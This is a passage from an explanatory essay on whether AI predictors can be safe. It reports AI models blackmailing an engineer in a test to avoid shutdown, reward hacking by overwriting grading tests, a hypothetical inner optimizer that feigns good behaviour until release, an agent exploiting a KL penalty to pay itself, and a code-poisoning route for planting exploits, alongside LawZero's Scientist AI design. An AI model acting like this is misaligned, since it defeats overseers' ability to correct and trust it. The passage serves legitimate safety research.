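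As an illustration, suppose there are ten million technical reports. Superhuman AIs wrote 10,000 of them and people wrote the rest. One in 10,000 of the human reports solves the problem, and so do half of the AI reports, which gives 999 human solutions and 5,000 AI solutions. A report picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being written by an AI, but a report that solves the problem has an 83% chance. If some of those AIs were dangerous, an accurate predictor would sometimes write what a dangerous AI would have written, including any hidden trap in the solution. This risk grows as people ask for more impressive documents.

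Cohen and Hutter's reply to the character destiny argument is weaker here because they assume that the true explanation of the training text is that people wrote it. That becomes less true as language models write more of the web, and a network trained on such text needs to predict AIs as well as people.

Christiano describes how an attacker could use this. The attacker publishes code in which each working exploit follows a stretch of typical language-model output. Such stretches are rare in code that people write but common when a model is generating. A network trained on the code could learn that an exploit tends to follow them, and then produce one after a long stretch of its own writing. The network would be predicting correctly, and the malicious goal would be the attacker's.

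### Does text about misbehaving AI make models misbehave?

To build an assistant, a developer usually starts by having a predictor continue text in which an AI assistant speaks. The training text contains many stories and essays about AIs that deceive people, so the predictor might predict that the assistant will do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and about 550 billion tokens of training data. One model received ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI using a list of blocked terms, which removed about 9% of the web text. Two more received the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in risky situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents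 and well in the other's.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to itself. They had written the synthetic documents around 2,671 of these questions, which came from articles and similar sources. Another 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. These are the results before any post-training:

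| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had a very large effect, which carried over to questions they didn't cover. The bad stories produced only a small rise, from 45% to 51%, which didn't carry over. Choosing at random between the two options would give 50%, so this rise is weak evidence that a model has learned to predict bad behaviour from an AI. Removing discussion of AI from the training text improved the answers to both sets of questions, which is stronger evidence that ordinary web text makes a model predict worse behaviour from an AI.

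The experiment measured which choices a pure predictor rates as likely for an AI assistant. Those ratings aren't a goal of the network, which would presumably predict different choices for a character described as a nurse or a pirate.

Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier found a similar effect in existing models, reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers wrote one set of documents in which Claude does this often and another in which it never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. A small Claude base model hacked 4.1% of tasks before training on either set, 7.2% after training on the first, and 2.9% after training on the second. One of the larger models tested didn't hack more after training on the first set,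 and the researchers don't know why.

### What survives post-training

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, using example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model that had read about good AIs. Even the model that had read about bad AIs did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

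Adding the good stories only in the last 1% of the base model's training worked almost as well as including them throughout. The misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2% with the late stories, against 13.2% when the stories ran throughout. According to an online summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, further training on harmless material moved the models back towards their rates before post-training. So post-training may hide a predictor's expectations without removing them.

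Hu and colleagues found less persistent effects. Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the added deception, and models stopped overwriting the tests that graded their code. Milder effects sometimes remained, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. In one follow-up, models trained on text about a reward-hacking Claude showed very little reward-seeking after post-training. But when the researchers then trained them in a toy setting that encouraged hacking, these models reasoned about reward much more than the other models did.

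Anthropic has since used the same idea as a remedy. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid shutdown. They concluded that the safety training had mostly covered chat, so a model acting as an agent fell back on what its original training text suggested an AI would do. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one such test when the AI in it wasn't named Claude. They then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs. Although none of the stories was designed to address blackmail, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

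This shows that the training text matters, but not that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* offers two other explanations that fit the same data. The model might have been imitating human blackmailers from fiction, in a scenario that strongly suggested blackmail, or reinforcement learning might have given it a weak drive for power. Training on many good stories could overwhelm either cause. The experiment that removed AI discussion from the training text tests the claim about evil AI stories more directly, but it used small models and multiple-choice questions.

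People also disagree about how much this matters for more advanced systems. According to the persona selection model, a hypothesis by Marks and colleagues summarised in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a network learns many characters from its training text, and post-training brings out and refines one of them as the assistant. If that's right, the characters in the training text matter a lot. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks post-training matters much more. Its article *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* points out that Claude behaves much more like the assistant Anthropic trained than like a robot from a film. The group also expects reinforcement learning on hard problems to make up a growing share of training, and to produce a drive to succeed that has little to do with science fiction.

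The results of Tice and colleagues suggest that the original text still matters, since a gap of 25 percentage points survived post-training. But their post-training included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples were mostly about misuse, so it barely addressed the behaviour they measured. The good stories also didn't prevent models from becoming broadly misaligned after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure in a 70-billion-parameter model that had already had post-training. About 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour didn't stop the model from becoming misaligned through reward hacking.

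### An inner optimizer that hides its goal

Good behaviour sometimes does not show which character a network has learned. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) raises the possibility that a model starting post-training takes "AI assistant" to mean an assistant that is secretly misaligned and behaves well while people are watching. An honest assistant would give the same answers, so post-training would have no bad answers to correct.

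In that case the deceiver is still a character. Hubinger and four co-authors described a more worrying version in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. An inner optimizer is a part of a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. The goal could be anything, say making as many copies as possible of a particular poem. Applied to a model that imitates people, the argument goes roughly like this:

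1. Training produces a network that contains an inner optimizer.
2. The optimizer works out that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs during training affect how its parameters change, and that its outputs after release will affect the world.
3. Bad predictions during training would lead the training program to change it, and it might lose its interest in the poem.
4. It therefore predicts well for as long as training lasts.
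5. After release, it starts making copies of the poem, and removes anyone who gets in the way.

A deceptive network's training loss could be as low as that of a harmless predictor. The network would predict accurately only as a means to another goal, so it doesn't need an accuracy goal in the sense of link A. Hubinger and his co-authors claimed that such deception could happen, but not that it was likely.

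Cohen and Hutter first object that the 2019 paper's examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a system's actions affect its later situations and rewards. People who cite the paper as evidence about imitators are extending it to a different algorithm. This is a fair objection to the evidence, but it doesn't show that the extended argument is wrong.

Their next objection, to step 2, is similar to their reply to the attention director argument. They say an inner optimizer can help the network predict while treating its world as one short computation that ends with the forecast. They add that it can plan perfectly well without a view about which object in the world it is. The objection has the same weakness as before, because the optimizer might get most of the beliefs in step 2 from reading about AI training.

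Cohen and Hutter also deny that the optimizer could protect itself in step 4. A network that imitates people well must contain machinery that works out what a person would write. During training, the optimizer only passes that machinery's answer on, and they think something far simpler could do that just as well. Training keeps adjusting parameters to improve the forecasts, so it should gradually replace the optimizer with a simpler part that always passes the answer on, or use the optimizer's parameters to improve the forecasts. The optimizer can't prevent this, because its only safe choice is to keep passing the answer on.

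If the optimizer and the imitating machinery share parameters, Cohen and Hutter expect similar pressure to remove the optimizer. They compare this to a network that learned to recognise both pictures and music and was then trained only on pictures. Its skill with music would fade as training repurposed the shared parameters for pictures. They say that none of this is conclusive and that it depends on the network's design.

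The objection is strongest if the optimizer doesn't help with prediction during training. Christiano expects it to help, because he thinks the best predictors will eventually contain something like the attention director. Training would then preserve the optimizer because it improves the forecasts. Training could still remove its interest in the poem, which doesn't improve them. But if that interest also motivated the optimizer to predict well, it's less obvious that training would remove it.

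The claims still in dispute are therefore that training would build such a part, that the part would learn about its own situation, and that an unrelated goal would survive many adjustments. Hubinger and his later co-authors are fairly hopeful about predictors. No experiment described here has found such a hidden goal in a pure next-word predictor.

### Hypotheses that contain strategic beings

Christiano's 2016 argument is about a predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data. It gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit, and drops programs that don't match the data.

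Some short programs would describe whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in some of them. These beings could guess that a predictor somewhere is running their universe as one of its hypotheses. They might then pick an important world at random, such as ours, and broadcast a copy of what its predictor observes. If they picked correctly, their broadcast would match all the data so far. The predictor would then give the broadcast weight in its predictions, and at a critical moment the beings could send something false. For example, a predictor of an engineer's typing might output code for an AI that serves the beings.

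Cohen and Hutter call this the Cartesian demon argument, after the demon that Descartes imagined feeding him false experiences. The goal here belongs to beings inside one of the predictor's hypotheses, and again not to the predictor itself.

The outcome depends on the lengths of the competing programs. If the program containing the beings is 20 bits longer than the best honest one, it has about a millionth of the honest program's weight, and its false message barely changes the forecast. If it is 10 bits shorter, it has 99.9% of their combined weight and effectively controls the output. The beings would also have to choose carefully when to mislead. If they gave the real next word a probability of 0.01 when the honest program gave it 0.25, their program's weight relative to the honest one would fall by a factor of 25 as soon as the real word arrived.

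Christiano suggested that the beings might have an advantage because an honest program is long, since it must specify both the laws of physics and where in the universe the data come from. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings' program must specify the same place, which adds the same number of bits to both programs. They propose a third program, which picks a random important world directly and leaves out the beings. They argue that it must be shorter than a program that describes a universe and its inhabitants and then has the inhabitants make the same choice. They add that if they were wrong, we should conclude that a demon is probably feeding us our experiences.

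The cancellation seems right to me, but the comparison with the third program is harder to settle. Specifying what makes a world important might take many bits, whereas a short program for a simple universe could leave its inhabitants to work that out. Cohen and Hutter answer that intelligent beings wouldn't necessarily bother with such a resource-intensive scheme, whose success they could never check. Nobody has calculated the programs' lengths, so the premise about which is shorter remains open.

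Whichever is shorter, the argument assumes a predictor very different from current language models. The ideal predictor can run any program, however much computation it needs. A real network has limited computation for each word, and simulating a civilisation to choose between "harbour" and "north" would be a very inefficient use of it.

### Why staying close to a predictor may not restrain an agent

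If none of these worries proved true, a developer would have a harmless predictor of, say, a trusted employee, and could naturally use it to constrain a more capable agent. Developers already do something similar in reinforcement learning, on the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do". They penalize the agent for drifting from the base model, and the penalty is the KL divergence of the agent's choices from the base model's.

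Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, found that this constraint can fail even if the predictor is good. Their result applies to a Bayesian predictor, which keeps many hypotheses about the trusted person and weighs them by the evidence. Such a predictor is supposed to be unsure in unfamiliar situations. It can't rule out that the person would do something odd, so it gives many odd actions a small probability.

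An agent can take advantage of that. Suppose the employee would never pay the company's money into an account the agent controls, but the predictor gives this a 1% chance during an unprecedented computer failure. An agent that makes the payment with certainty incurs a penalty of −ln 0.01, or 4.61 nats. A developer who tolerates an average drift of 0.1 nats per word allows 50 nats over a 500-word answer, enough for ten such choices. If the payment earns a large reward, the agent will accept the penalty. Raising the penalty would help, but it would also keep the agent closer to the predictor in ordinary work, where people wanted it to do better.

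In this example, the predictor estimated what the employee might do, and the agent treated anything the employee might do as permitted. The predictor made no mistake and pursued no goal. More capable agents should be better at finding ways to exploit such estimates. Language models only approximate a Bayesian predictor, so the proof doesn't show how often agents that use them would do this.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the principle with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent would then avoid the payment because the employee might not make it, even if she probably would according to the predictor. The method relies on an imitator that asks a person for help when uncertain. So far, the method requires too much computation to use without approximations.

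## The Scientist AI proposal for a predictor with no stake in outcomes

Most of the worries in the previous section are about a network that learned to continue human text. Scientist AI would instead learn to take a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and return the probability that the statement is true.

The proposal comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* introduced it in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues set out a formal safety argument in July 2026. They call the predictor "disinterested" because its training gives it no stake in the effects of its answers. They want to contain the AI during training, so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all, whereas older oracle designs contained a finished superintelligence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio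 described the idea as getting safety by building in honesty.

Michael Cohen co-wrote both papers. He and Marcus Hutter also wrote the defence of imitation discussed earlier, so the two defences aren't independent opinions, though they use different arguments.

### Claims and facts in the training data

Before training, a process called contextualization records direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts. It records nearly everything else as "communication acts", noting who said what, where and when. For example, a Flat Earth Society web page claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The training data would record that the page made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false.

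The predictor could still learn only what people tend to say. To prevent this, the training makes it estimate whether a claim is true whenever it explains why someone made the claim. A companion network called the Explainer generates possible explanations for a record, and the predictor gives each one a probability. Bengio and colleagues expect true explanations to receive high probabilities because each can account for many records. If a drug works, for example, that fact helps explain reports from many clinics.

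In the earlier example about bats, a next-word predictor gave "blind" a probability of 0.8 because 80% of the texts said so. Suppose people would repeat this saying equally often whether or not bats could see. Their claims are then no evidence either way, and a predictor that started at 50% should stay there. If the data also contain an experiment whose result is 50 times more likely if bats can see, the probability that they can see rises to 50/51, or 98%. (These numbers are invented.)

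This way of updating gives the Bayesian posterior, which is the target of the training:

Pₙ(y) = P₀(y | Dₙ)

Here P₀ is the prior, the probabilities before any data, and Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records. The training objective is zero if the predictor's answers match the posterior on every question, and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a problem this large, so a real network would only approximate it. The posterior can also be wrong if the data are poor, but Bengio and colleagues call it honest because its answers don't depend on the effects they would have.

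The Scientist AI proposal specifies what contextualization must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it. This gap is serious because a program that mislabeled a press release as a measurement would train the predictor to treat advertising as fact. The proposal says such errors will probably be rare and calls for data checks to catch them.

### Published answers as interventions

Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to treat its own published answers as events that can change what happens next but are not evidence about the past. Similarly, a falling barometer is evidence of rain, but pushing its needle down by hand isn't.

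The predictor must therefore answer questions such as "What is the chance of a petrol shortage if the system publishes a forecast of 10%?" In the earlier example, the answer is 25%, and it rises to 40% if the system publishes 40%. The predictor answers both questions and doesn't choose which forecast to publish.

A separate program, the scaffold, makes that choice. It looks for a fixed point, and if there are several, it chooses among them using rules that people have written and checked. In the bank-run example, it could publish 10% instead of 90% because a run does more harm.

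If no fixed point exists, the scaffold can publish the forecast with the smallest mismatch. This could harm patients in the earlier intensive care example, where the smallest mismatch comes from publishing exactly 70%, which leaves them without extra care.

The scaffold also has a guardrail that can withhold an answer. It uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a harmful event if the system publishes the answer and if it publishes nothing, then compares the two in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance of harm if the user learns this. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, the log-odds would rise from −4.60 to −0.85. That increase of 3.75 would exceed any sensible limit, so the system returns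 "noprediction".

The guardrail works only if publishing no forecast is safe. If the hospital gives no extra care when it has no forecast, publishing 70% is no worse than publishing nothing, so the guardrail allows it. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis.

Small risks can also add up. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the effects accumulated, a 1% chance would become a 60% chance. Limiting each answer doesn't guarantee an acceptable total risk, so the safety argument assumes that the guardrail keeps the total acceptable when it uses the honest posterior.

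### Training that ignores consequences

The guardrail gets its estimates from the predictor, so a predictor with a hidden goal could get harmful answers released by underestimating their harm. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent such goals with consequence-invariant training, in which no step may favour or penalise a predictor for the actual effects of its published answers, or for the effects developers expect or want.

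LawZero compares a predictor that makes its own forecasts come true to a player on Brazil's World Cup team who predicts a defeat and then loses on purpose. Consequence-invariant training would never reward a predictor for influencing outcomes in this way.

The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers. Training can penalise it for a forecast that differs from the posterior, but not for causing a bad outcome. Developers must also use only the fixed data to choose between saved versions of the network. This rules out the kind of selection after release that produced steering in earlier experiments. If records of the predictor's effects later enter a larger dataset, they can influence only a new training run.

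Ordinary next-word training on stored text already meets most of this requirement, because its loss depends only on text that has already been written. Scientist AI differs from a base model mainly in what it predicts and in having a guardrail.

The formal version uses relabelling. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin after the system's release. Now swap heads and tails in every possible future and leave the past unchanged. The prior can't tell the difference, because both results were equally likely. Write σ for a relabelling of this kind, and σQ for the predictor that answers each question as predictor Q would answer the relabelled question. If Q gives heads 70%, σQ gives tails 70%. Consequence-invariant training must satisfy two conditions, where J is the training objective:

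J(σQ) = J(Q)

Probability that a training step turns σQ into σQ′ = probability that it turns Q into Q′

If forecasting heads made heads more likely, a developer who rewarded heads would give Q a better score than σQ, which would break the first condition.

Bengio and colleagues prove that these relabellings do not affect the posterior, but they usually do affect a half-trained network because its errors are asymmetric. The researchers therefore impose the conditions only on the training. They acknowledge that the property is difficult to test or certify from a system's behaviour, so developers would have to build it into the objective and the training program.

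### The random walk

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that starts at zero on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. Before each move, the predictor publishes a forecast of the chance that the marker will go right. The true chance is then set to that forecast, except that it can't go below 25% or above 75%, so publishing any forecast within those limits makes it correct.

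A predictor could use this to steer the marker to 5. It would publish a 75% chance of an upward move whenever the marker was below 5, 25% whenever it was above, and 50% at 5, and every forecast would still be correct. The marker would take ten moves on average to get there from zero, and would then spend about 78% of its time within one step of 5.

The relevant relabelling is a mirror that swaps left and right. If a predictor is unaffected by it, its forecasts at position z and at the mirror position −z must satisfy

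Q(right at z) = 1 − Q(right at −z)

| Where the forecasts push the marker | Chance of "right" at 3 | Chance of "right" at −3 | Does this satisfy the equation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Towards 5 | 75% | 75% | No |
| Towards 0 | 25% | 75% | Yes |
| Towards 5 or −5, whichever is nearer | 75% | 25% | Yes |

The equation rules out steering towards 5. Bengio and colleagues admit that it doesn't rule out steering towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The last row follows from the same equation. If the harm were moving far from the start in either direction, the symmetry would give no protection.

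In a variation, the marker moves around a ring and a random shift after release makes every starting position equally likely. A consequence-invariant predictor then can't favour any position. The protection therefore depends on the number of symmetries, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse for real situations. It also depends on the prior. If the prior gave probability 1 to the system publishing one particular set of forecasts, those forecasts would count as consequence-invariant even if they steered the marker to 5.

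The mirror test is particularly weak at detecting an accuracy goal. In this example, a forecast of 75% or 25% has an expected log loss of 0.562 nats, compared with 0.693 for a forecast of 50%, so a system that wanted a low loss would push the marker in either direction. Training that rewarded low loss on the moves after publication would give a predictor and its mirror image the same score, so that training would pass the test. The requirement stated in words forbids such a reward. Bengio and colleagues argue that the formal property also excludes rewards for one outcome over another that was equally likely, but they leave the exact relationship between the two requirements to future work.

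Training can also treat mirror images alike and still produce a lopsided predictor. It might produce one that steers to 5, as long as the mirror image of its starting network would have been equally likely to become one that steers to −5. The symmetry doesn't show that either predictor is unlikely.

### The safety bound

The main theorem addresses that problem. Developers choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen limit, compared with never publishing anything. This definition takes its probabilities from the honest posterior, so it can miss a hazard that the data don't reveal.

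Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into narrow bands by their training loss and prove that

probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the networks' parameters are random. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the fraction of dangerous predictors in a band. If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. If C_bad were a trillion instead, the bound would be 100%, which is useless.

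The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous fraction is at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so the average over the bands is at most C_bad × R_shell. The paper argues that both factors are small, which is the difficult part, but does not prove it.

The argument for R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In one example, the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm requires it to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band made each mistake, independently of the others, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

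An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument. Suppose a predictor's errors cover a million questions, of which 10,000 matter for the harm. If the errors point in a random direction, those 10,000 questions account for 1% of the total squared error on average. By the paper's formula, the chance that they account for 2% or more is below 10⁻⁸⁴⁹.

These tiny numbers depend on the errors being close to independent, and a network's errors usually aren't, because the same parameters produce all of its answers. A single internal rule that underestimated harm in one kind of conversation could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If one network in a million had such a rule, R_shell would be at least one in a million, however many questions there were. Bengio and colleagues say their theorem doesn't assume independence, and the rarity could disappear if dangerous errors lie in directions that many low-loss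 networks share.

A commenter in the forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* made a related point about the 2025 proposal. People probably wouldn't consider picking parameters at random until a network gets a low loss safer than ordinary training. Yet R_shell concerns exactly these networks, and the bound requires dangerous ones to be extremely rare among them.

The assumption about C_bad is even more important, because it means that training doesn't concentrate on dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues defend it by pointing out that training never rewards harmful consequences, so any concentration would have to be accidental. But training could favour dangerous predictors because they predict well. If accurate prediction required an inner optimizer, and inner optimizers tended to have goals of their own, rewarding accuracy could make such goals more common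 even if training never measured consequences. This is consistent with the theorem, but C_bad would then be large.

A weaker result doesn't require this assumption. With enough training, the predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior is. This result doesn't cover real networks, because their training always stops before that point.

Researchers could try to refute the bound by training many predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. If they found many, they could reject a claim that the dangerous fraction was tiny. Finding none would be much less informative, because even if the search never missed a dangerous predictor, 300 runs without one would show only that the rate was probably below about 1%.

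LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that, under clearly stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system, and that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Nobody has verified those conditions for a real network, and the claim about accuracy and safety is premature without a working system to compare with others.

### What the predictor knows but doesn't state

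A network might also represent something internally that its answers don't reveal. The earlier example of the stolen diamond came from work on this problem. Scientist AI is designed to reduce it by having the Explainer give its reasons in ordinary language. The predictor assigns each reason a probability, and the training penalises probabilities that contradict one another. An explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support the answer should therefore increase the loss.

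This helps only with knowledge that the network can put into words. Bengio and colleagues accept that the method could miss other internal representations, including an inner optimizer that produced sensible explanations while distorting a few safety estimates. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* argues that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. Withholding matters more in a guardrail than in an answer about the weather, because the guardrail could release a dangerous recipe if the predictor's stated probability of harm left out something the network represented internally. Bengio and colleagues rely on their bound to argue that this kind of sustained distortion is unlikely, so the argument again depends on C_bad and R_shell.

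### Turning forecasts into actions

No one independent of the 2026 paper appears to have published criticism of it, but forum writers criticised the 2025 version, and some of their objections still apply.

One critic argued in discussion that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems, because a network that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player when someone plays the highest-rated move. Another participant replied that an agent chooses its outputs to cause an outcome, so it would change them if people were going to respond differently, while an oracle would give the same answers. This is close to the test that Kenton and colleagues applied to the mouse and the cheese, and it's a good reason not to call the rating network an agent. But the network and a program that plays the highest-rated moves together form a system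 that chooses moves in order to win.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that someone could ask how to cure cancer and receive a plan that included building an agent. In the 2026 design, the predictor only gives probabilities, so the plan would have to come from somewhere else. However, the scaffold may take suggestions from an untrusted agent and use the predictor to check them. The essay also argues that a system can't learn cause and effect without acting or making causal assumptions. A commenter replied that some useful assumptions are easy to supply, for example that causes usually come before their effects. The predictor can also learn from experiments other people have run, but the scaffold or a human scientist would have to provide any new ones it needs.

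Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, say that agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning what a system can do. Their design limits the last two. A scaffold that searches the web and runs programs gives the whole system more affordances, and if the scaffold chooses actions to reach a result, it also adds goal-directedness. The safety argument doesn't cover agents built this way, although LawZero is working on them.

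The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, data selected to cause harm, or interactions among predictors. A well-calibrated answer could still help a poisoner if the guardrail failed to block it.

### No experiments yet

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments, and there appears to be no published test of the complete design. They propose several checks, such as asking the predictor about the same claim in different languages or comparing its answers for "X is true" and "someone said X".

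The predictor wouldn't start from an existing language model, so the safety argument doesn't apply to the base models that developers have already built. In principle, it could still predict the next word, as a base model does. Given "The ferry to the island leaves from the", someone could ask for the probability that the text continues with "harbour", and then ask about every other token. Bengio and colleagues think a network could learn to do this with the same data and computing power as an ordinary language model, but they haven't tested it.

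The Scientist AI proposal suggests taking an existing language model and training it further with the new objective and contextualized data, which would be cheaper than training one from scratch. Comparing it with the original could show whether the method makes a model more honest or better at reasoning. But any hidden goals the model already had might survive the extra training, so the experiment couldn't show what would happen if the predictor learned this way from the start.
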